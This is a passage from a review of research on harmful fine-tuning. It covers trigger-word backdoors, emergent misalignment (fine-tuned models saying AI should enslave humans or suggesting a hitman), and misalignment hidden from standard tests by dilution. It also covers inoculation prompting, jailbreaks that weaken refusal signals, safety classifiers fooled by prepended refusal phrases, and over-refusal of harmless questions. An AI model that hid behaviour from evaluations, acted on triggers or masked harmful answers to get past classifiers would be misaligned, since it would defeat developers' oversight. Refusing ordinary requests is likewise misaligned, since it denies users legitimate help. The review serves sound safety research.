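Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it took only five updates to the parameters.

Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples helped, but GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was still 23.0%, far above the original 1.8%.

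They also trained a model on harmful answers to requests that ended with three extra words, and on refusals of requests without those words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the extra words and 63.3% of those with them. Because it had learned to link the harmful behaviour to those words, a safety test that left them out would have missed most of it.

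### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad answers to one kind of request can make it behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) calls this emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

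The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

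In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users had explicitly requested it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers imply. A programmer who secretly plants a security flaw is acting maliciously, unlike one who supplies it for a class.

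Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. A developer who measures only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad advice on medicine, money and extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not require earlier safety tuning.

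Diluting harmful training examples with benign ones can hide the misalignment they cause. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when the system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

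### How inoculation prompting works

The control in which users requested insecure code suggests a remedy, which two teams published in October 2025 in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The developer inserts an instruction to behave badly into each bad training example, trains the model on the bad answer with the ordinary loss, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

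Prompts that limit the damage are meant for training data that teaches a model something useful and something unwanted at once. For example, code that cheats on its tests, known as reward hacking, teaches the model to cheat but also shows it how to write Python.

Tan and colleagues tested the method in a harmless setting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and wanted it to learn only the capitals. During training, the system prompt was "You always respond in Spanish." When they then replaced it with a neutral prompt, the model answered new questions in capitalised English 75% of the time, compared with 2% without inoculation. The result varied a lot with the wording of the neutral prompt, and another wording gave only 35%.

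Tan and colleagues then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They used the same system prompt for all three: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When the prompt was removed after training, these models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same data without it. However, the prompt, which described malice only in general terms, did not stop them from writing insecure code.

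### Why the instruction changes what the model learns

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer more probable, so training on it changes the model less. Suppose a model gives the first word of "People only clap because you've stopped" a probability of 0.02 after the user's request. The loss on that word is 3.91, and training raises the word's score with a strength of 0.98. With the added instruction "You write cruel messages", the probability might be 0.60, which reduces the loss to 0.51 and the strength to 0.40.

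Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple formula for how much of an unwanted trait the model picks up:

$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,\big(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the trait when the instruction is absent. On the right, *T*<sub>data</sub> is the level of the trait in the training answers, and *T*<sub>prompted</sub> is the level the original model shows when given the instruction. *k* is the share of the change under the instruction that carries over when the instruction is absent. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the training answers.

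Suppose cruelty is scored from 0 to 100. The training answers score 80, and the original model scores 5 normally and 70 when instructed to be cruel. With *k* at 0.9, inoculated training raises the model's normal score by 0.9 × (80 − 70), or 9 points, to 14. Ordinary training would raise it to 80.

Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* for 32 combinations of instructions, training data and traits such as brevity and playfulness. It was usually close to 1, so the model carried nearly everything it learned over to ordinary use. Inoculation worked in those tests because the instruction already brought out the unwanted trait, leaving little to learn. The drawback is that an instruction can also bring out a trait the developer wants to teach. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so inoculating against playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy.

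The formula also implies that an instruction protects better if it brings out more of the bad behaviour in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues found this in four settings, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without training on each one. This is harder with safety-tuned models, which may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, and that the best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser.

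Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They trained a model to answer in German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on more German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German under the Bob prompt. The Alice prompt kept the German training from affecting answers under the Bob prompt only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

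Another explanation is that the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction, as GPT-3.5 did with three extra words. If that were the whole explanation, any fixed instruction would work, but Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" worked much worse than ones describing the bad behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, and the ways the behaviour returns suggest that models also learn this association.

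### Tests on toxic replies

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on 24,000 persuasive and toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. As inoculation, they instructed the model to write a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five instructions reduced harassment more than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at the time of use. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than milder wording. An instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system did not work, perhaps because it doesn't describe the behaviour.

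A later test on larger models was less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used the same task with an improved form of inoculation from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). This form adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions to train the model to behave well too. The table shows average harassment scores, from 0 to 100, when nobody asked the models to be unpleasant.

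| Model | Ordinary training | Inoculation with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 8.8 | 20.3 |

For toxic text, at least, inoculation is not a dependable defence, since it helped a little on two models and made the third much worse. A method called GRAFT directs what the model learns from marked examples into separate parameters, which the developer then deletes. It did better than inoculation on Qwen and OLMo, with scores of 3.8 and 4.5.

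### How the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the bad behaviour if the prompt resembles the one from training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a prompt included the formatting instruction that accompanied those answers, models trained in the usual way gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the researchers added the inoculation instruction to the prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

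It was hard to predict which cues would bring the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction, often brought it back. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording.

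*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found the same weakness in the method that uses a special warning token. Misalignment on scenarios like those in training rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned the token, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a "sandbox" instead.

These cues may have a similar effect inside the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that produced activations similar to those under the training instruction. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is only a correlation, but it would explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a cue.

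Inoculation can also make bad behaviour easier to request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. After inoculated training on code that cheats, Qwen2.5 7B cheated more when told to than a model trained without inoculation, and complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. The model trained on toxic Reddit replies, however, was less abusive when told to be mean.

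### Use at Anthropic

According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. That research tested the models without the training instruction, so the figure doesn't measure how they behave when a cue is present.

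Anthropic's training differs from most of the experiments above in ways that may help. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself under the instruction, which it was already more likely to produce. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on them. With the training instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. This on-policy training also removed the effect of two similar but harmless prompts. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3 32B.

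When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, including the written reasoning also reduced the rate of misaligned answers, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which may work as a longer inoculation instruction.

### An instruction that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from bringing the behaviour back by replacing the English instruction with a new token. They first taught a model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same request, once with the bad trait and once without, and the model had to, for example, identify whether an answer had the trait. During this step they adjusted only the numbers representing the token and kept the model frozen. They then used the token as the inoculation instruction and deleted it before the model was put into use,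 so nothing a user types can produce it.

The token worked well on reckless advice. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, a Qwen model inoculated with an English instruction gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when someone typed that instruction. A model inoculated with the token did so 0.1% of the time in response to the same words. Excluding comparisons that could not show a difference, the rates across the datasets that cause emergent misalignment were 12% to 32% for models inoculated with English instructions and at most 8% for those inoculated with the token.

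The behaviour was still in the model, and an automated search with access to the parameters found prompts that revived much of it on Gemma and some on OLMo, though not on Qwen. The method therefore suits companies that control access to their models better than it suits those that publish the parameters. The token also failed to prevent harassment or sycophancy, which in this test meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and OLMo learned less of what the researchers wanted to teach it.

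### Inoculation and recognition

Inoculation and training with harmful prefixes both put something harmful before the text the model learns to write, but they teach the model opposite responses to the harmful material. The table uses the message about the classmate's singing as an example.

| Method | Context | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | The request | "People only clap because you've stopped" |
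| Inoculation | "You write cruel messages" and the request | "People only clap because you've stopped" |
| Harmful prefix | The request and "People only clap" | "I won't write something meant to hurt her" |

Inoculation keeps the harmful answer as the training target, so the model practises writing it, whereas in DeRTa it practises refusing. The loss usually excludes the instruction, but when *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) included both the instruction and the request, inoculation had a stronger effect on other traits that appeared in the same examples.

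Inoculated training doesn't require the model to detect harm. The instruction specifies the cruelty in advance, so the model can produce the right kind of answer without judging the request or the answer. A model trained with harmful prefixes gets no such instruction and has to respond to the harmful words themselves.

Inoculation seems to depend on the model already being able to recognise the behaviour. Instructions worked when they described the bad behaviour, and "You are Alice." worked only after the model had learned how Alice behaves. Africa and Holmes's token also had to get its meaning from distinctions a frozen model could already make.

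A model may still get better at recognising harm by learning to write it, as Li and colleagues found when they pretrained models on 4chan posts. But the inoculation experiments measured only what the models wrote, and did not use probes or ask the models to classify harmful text before and after training. A developer who wants refusals has to teach them separately. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data, and Tan and colleagues suggest inoculating a model before its safety tuning, but neither team tested its suggestion.

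## Whether recognising harm leads to refusing it

Training a model on harmful text is supposed to make it safer partly by teaching it to recognise harm. This mechanism works only if a model that recognises harm better also refuses more reliably. SLUNG improved probe scores, for example, and safety verdicts in pretraining raised recall to 91%, but neither result measures refusals.

A model can recognise harmful requests well and still rarely refuse them. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a probe on Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model with little safety tuning, separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly at its best layer, yet the model rarely refused the harmful ones. Steering the model towards refusal either left its answers unchanged or turned them into nonsense, because safety tuning had left almost no refusal behaviour to strengthen.

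### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Models that do refuse harmful requests also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the two representations by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the model's answer. The second is a formatting token, one of a few that chat software adds after the request to mark the start of the model's turn.

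When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last formatting token they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mostly reflect whether it is harmful, while those at the last formatting token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal develops at those tokens.

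The researchers then computed a direction for harmfulness from the first position and compared it with the direction for refusal. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They added a question to each harmless request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

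When the researchers presented *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to bring out the words a model uses to refuse, which may be shallower than a decision to decline.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. They used this finding to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests using the model's own activations. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

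### How much of a model's understanding refusal uses

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended this research to four open models and found that they differ. It used stories, fables and ethical judgements to measure how each model represents moral content in general, then measured how much of that content affects refusal.

OLMo 3 was the main model studied because its developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. Its representation of moral content formed early. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the representation already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the final pretrained version, and later training rotated it only once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. If other models develop in the same way, pretraining data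 can shape how a model represents harm but has little effect on whether it refuses.

To test cause and effect, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between matched requests. Swapping 16 directions of moral content produced 66% of the effect of a full swap on the model's moral judgements, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction had a similar effect on refusal, at 33%. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, and a confidence interval for the contrast includes zero.

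In Llama 3.1, by contrast, moral content affected refusal (85%) about as much as judgement (79%), and disabling refusal lowered the accuracy of the model's moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Disabling refusal barely changed OLMo 3's moral judgements, and results for Qwen2.5 were inconclusive. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS, the directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular, as the earlier research would predict, but refusal also depended on what the model wrote while reasoning. When given reasoning that excused a harmful request, the model complied in 6 cases out of 10.

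The earlier evidence from steering held up less well. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of a larger Qwen model's judgements. An initial effect on Llama 3.1 disappeared when the experiment was repeated with a random direction of the same strength as a control. The claim that harm and refusal appear separately in the activations is therefore safer than the claim that the harmfulness direction controls judgements of harm and the refusal direction controls refusal.

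If a model's signals for harmfulness and refusal are separate, developers could try to join them. *HARC* describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the request and the answer, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

### Recognition that survives when refusal fails

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap between recognising harm and refusing it can become. The researchers fine-tuned three safety-tuned models, one of them specialised in code, on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then trained new probes on each model to tell harmful requests about computer security from harmless ones, using 300 of each. In the later layers, the probes' AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 1 is perfect) stayed above 0.97. Yet the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests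 in the cybersecurity part of HarmBench.

A newly trained probe can find information that has moved to a different place in the activations, where the model's refusal behaviour may no longer use it. Tian and colleagues saw signs of such a move in five models, where harmful fine-tuning rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by an average of 54 degrees.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training probes on the original models and applying them unchanged after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

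At the end of the request, the old probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last formatting token, the typical gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held. In the weakened versions, the probe missed 39% of harmful requests. The harmful requests that a model complied with had also moved furthest towards the harmless side. These results closely match the two positions that Zhao and colleagues identified, but they do not show that the change at the second position caused the compliance.

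*SafeDepth* (2026) found the same mismatch in individual prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the middle of the network produced a danger signal, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

### Models that judge a task harmful and do it anyway

Probes show only what a researcher can extract from a model, so asking the model for its judgement is a more direct test.

*SEAM* (2026) tested whether recognising harm leads to refusal in computer-use agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating websites. When the models were shown the pages of a task and allowed to reason, they flagged 90% to 97% of harmful tasks as ones to stop, and only 9% to 15% of similar harmless ones. When they carried out the tasks, they often confirmed the harmful action anyway. Asking them for a judgement at the point of confirmation reduced harmful actions by only 11.5 percentage points. By then, the fact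 that made the action harmful was often several screens back, and the agents rarely took it into account.

How often models recognise a harm but still assist with it depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that models correctly identified the harm but still gave guidance in 4% of cases for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance. In the surveillance cases, models described the threat to civil liberties and then supplied detailed system designs. Safety tuning probably covers trafficking much more thoroughly, which would explain the difference.

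A model may also fail to apply its judgement because the task looks innocent. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts to translate, summarise or use in other ordinary tasks. When asked to translate, the models gave harmful responses for 51% of the texts on average. Telling them to check the content for safety first reduced such responses substantially, so the models could recognise much of the harm when prompted to look for it. Some of these responses are not clearly failures, since a moderator, for example, may have a good reason to translate a threat.

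### Refusals that turn harmful

A model that starts its answer with a refusal may still go on to produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen code model on harmful programming examples and gave it 110 requests from HarmBench. They grouped the requests by the model's probability of opening with a refusal. The answer turned harmful after the refusal in 22 of the 32 cases where that probability was above 0.9, and in 52 of the 68 where it was between 0.6 and 0.9.

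These answers reverse the order in DeRTa's training data, where responses start harmfully and end in a refusal. Because a model can apologise and then give harmful content, a high probability of "I'm sorry" is a poor measure of safety after harmful fine-tuning.

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose, SafeHold, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The company does not try to find the harmful examples. Instead, it adds two terms to the training loss:

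$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, even if every answer in it is harmful. The other two terms use eight harmful requests from AdvBench and one fixed two-sentence refusal, which the company chooses in advance.

The anchor term keeps the start of the answer close to what the original model would have written. For each of the eight requests, it compares the current probabilities *p* for the first token with the original probabilities *q*:

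$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and is zero when fine-tuning has not changed the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the original model began with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If fine-tuning reverses these figures, the sum is 1.76. If it changes them only to 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.04.

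The refusal term is the average loss over all the tokens of the fixed refusal, where the model predicts each token from the request and the refusal so far. Harmful fine-tuning probably makes the later tokens of a refusal less likely, so training on this term would have more error to correct than ordinary refusal training does.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples covering many subjects, then tested them on three sets of requests for harmful code. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) with different parts of the method.

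| Added to the customer's loss | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| Anchor | 71.9% |
| Anchor and the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal | 43.3% |
| Anchor and whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Training on the whole refusal made the largest difference, as the answers that turned harmful suggested it would. The best of five other defences reached 47.4%. SafeHold did more than preserve existing refusals, because it also did better than the original models, which complied with 52.0% of the requests before any fine-tuning. Its safety data consisted of only eight requests.

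The gain in safety did not come from refusing everything. The SafeHold models fully refused 2.7% of the safe questions in XSTest, compared with 4.3% for the original models. They solved 48.4% of a set of ordinary programming problems, compared with 42.0% for the originals and 38.2% for models that underwent harmful fine-tuning without a defence.

However, the method is sensitive to the weight on the refusal term. Averaged over the same tests, halving the weight raises the ASR from 23% to about 49%, and doubling it raises the ASR to about 38%. A company with different models or data might need to retune the weight. The refusal term also never places a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, so it gives the model no practice in abandoning one.

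### Reading the harm signal during an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al.) found that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues, if the signal is read at the right tokens.

The researchers collected harmful and harmless conversations and examined the activations at different points in each answer. At the token the model had just written, the two kinds of conversation were hard to separate, and became harder to separate as the answer went on. When the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn, the separation at those tokens improved as the answer got longer. Simple probes trained on the activations at those tokens were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, across several families of models.

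A likely reason is that safety tuning has trained models to begin refusals right after these tokens. When the tokens reappear in the middle of an answer, the model treats what it has written so far, including the harmful content, as something to respond to.

The researchers built two defences on this, neither of which changes the model's parameters. In the "rethinking" version, the software pauses at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It inserts the formatting tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer with it. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. The other version applies a probe to the inserted tokens and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

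Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate was below 25% after 100 harmful tokens. Rethinking raised it to over 95%, even after 500. The probe stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also cut the success rates of several well-known jailbreaks from over 50% to below 3%.

The rethinking version depends on the model's tendency to refuse, and it worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weak safety tuning. The probe version worked almost perfectly on the same model. The model's activations contained a signal of harm, but the model did not act on it. The paper counts both outcomes as refusals, although in the probe version the software stops the answer and the model itself does not decline.

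Asking the model whether its previous response was harmful also worked surprisingly well. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused on its own, but when asked, it identified at least 95% of the harmful answers. However, asking also raised refusals of XSTest questions from 14.0% to 20.6%, and the method failed on reasoning models.

### Classifiers that trust a refusal phrase

In the cases so far, the model recognised harm but failed to act on it. Sometimes models also recognise harm less well than they seem to. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited safety classifiers, the separate models that companies use to check a chatbot's answers, and found that many treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the whole answer is safe.

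The training data appears to be the cause. WildGuardMix, a widely used collection, has 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none of them labelled "harmful". In another collection, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 such refusals have that label. Developers usually get safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models that don't, so the data rarely includes answers that refuse but are still harmful. A classifier trained on such data can score well by detecting refusals.

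To test this, Feng and colleagues added a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful answers, leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows the share of all harmful answers that a classifier caught in their original form but passed as harmless with at least one of three refusal phrases in front. The control column shows the same share for three unrelated or neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France.

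| Classifier | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful answers without the refusal phrases, so adding them reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, while a full apology and refusal changed 37.7%. Phrases in the middle or at the end of an answer also changed verdicts.

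The two classifiers based on Aegis2 were hardly affected. Its developers had added 5,200 varied safe answers, including some that explained the danger or offered other help, so a refusal phrase was less useful for telling safe answers from harmful ones. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the data caused the result.

Feng and colleagues repaired seven classifiers without retraining them, by finding and switching off the internal components responsible for the shortcut. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers that also label refusals still did so almost as well as before.

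Developers choosing harmful examples should make sure that no surface feature reveals the label. Some harmful answers should contain refusals, apologies or warnings, and some safe answers should contain none. Lyu and colleagues' training examples already include harmful passages inside refusals. The wording of requests should not reveal the label either. DCR pairs dangerous questions with similarly worded innocent ones, which prevents a model from relying on alarming words.

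These errors could also spread from a classifier to the models it helps to train. Qwen3Guard supplied the verdicts for Safety Reflection Pretraining, and its 0.6-billion-parameter version was among the classifiers that Feng and colleagues found to make these errors. A model trained on such verdicts might learn to mark its own harmful answer as safe if the answer begins with an apology, though nobody has tested this.

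### What probe and classifier scores can support

Probes can also learn shortcuts. Cao and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from different collections, and their probes distinguished the two almost perfectly. On requests from new collections, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 even in the original models, and to as low as 0.67 when the harmless requests had been written to look harmful. A probe score is therefore more convincing if the test includes new sources and harmless text that resembles harmful text.

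Even if SLUNG's better probe scores are sound, they give little reason to expect more refusals, because fine-tuned models can keep the harm signal and still refuse less. The better scores are still useful to a company that runs the model itself, because it can attach a probe and block the answer when the probe detects harm. They offer little protection once people can download the model and remove the probe.

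To show that a model refuses better, researchers have to give it both harmful and harmless requests and read its answers to the end. Counting refusal phrases is not enough, because it would have counted all 22 answers that began as refusals and then turned harmful as refusals. An automatic judge can make the same mistake if it was trained on data like WildGuardMix. For their main tests, Tian and colleagues told the judge model to score such answers by what came after the refusal. People checked half of the verdicts and agreed with every one they checked.

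## Effects on helpfulness

Training a model to recognise and refuse harm can make it less useful, because it may refuse harmless requests or get worse at ordinary tasks such as mathematics. These problems need separate tests. Most tests of general ability contain nothing that looks dangerous, so a model can score as well as before even if it now refuses harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

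### DeRTa on harmless questions

Llama 3 70B kept nearly all of its general ability after DeRTa, but it refused almost two thirds of the safe questions in XSTest. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* gives these results:

| Training | Over-refusal on XSTest | Average ASR over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety tuning | 18.8% | 70.6% |
| DeRTa | 64.0% | 8.8% |
| DeRTa with 200 borderline examples | 18.0% | 13.2% |

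RTO is a likely cause of the extra refusals, because it trains the model to write "sorry" even when the answer so far is harmless by itself, such as "People only clap". The researchers did not measure over-refusal for RTO and harmful prefixes separately, so this explanation is untested.

Borderline examples are harmless requests that look harmful. Adding 200 of them to the training data brought over-refusal back to its level under standard safety tuning. Attacks then succeeded 50% more often than before, but still far less often than against the model with standard safety tuning. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off, and Meta built its own borderline dataset for Llama 3.

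However, the 200 examples came from XSTest, and the researchers tested the model on the remaining questions. The training had not included those questions, but it had included others by the same authors, written to the same few patterns. The 18.0% result therefore shows that a model can learn to handle XSTest's kind of question, but it is weaker evidence about harmless requests that look alarming in other ways.

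The test was probably also small. If all 200 examples came from XSTest's 250 safe questions, only 50 remained for testing, and 18.0% of 50 is nine refusals. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. Lu, Xu and colleagues also trained on XSTest questions, but they tested DCR on four other collections as well.

### Harmless wording in harmful requests

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording, and a model that learns to refuse the request may learn to associate all of that wording with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove only the harm from a training request about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The result was a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally.

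The starting model was a version of Llama 3 whose refusals other developers had removed. It refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests before safety tuning and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71%. The rate fell as the wording moved further from the training requests, reaching 45% for the loosest paraphrases. Llama 2 learned to refuse after a short agreeable opening, and its refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests still rose from 22% to 67%, so putting text before the refusal, as harmful prefixes do, doesn't prevent overrefusal.

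Xue and colleagues then trained models on the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. OR-Bench is a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and its hard subset contains those that even strong models tend to refuse.

| Measure | Before safety tuning | With ordinary examples | With matched examples |
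|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of GSM8K mathematics questions | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics questions, but the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench requests. As with DeRTa, the borderline data made the model somewhat less safe.

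Refusing 96% of school mathematics questions is an extreme case, and the training method may explain much of it. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the same ordinary examples, the model refused none of the mathematics questions, though it still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench requests. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an answer that apologised and then helped would count as a refusal.

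### Refusal phrases tied to keywords

The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects how broadly a model refuses requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the safe answers in a safety-tuning dataset into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the safe answers. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with requests from three test sets, two of which (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) contain harmful requests.

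| Safe answers in training | XSTest, safe questions | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
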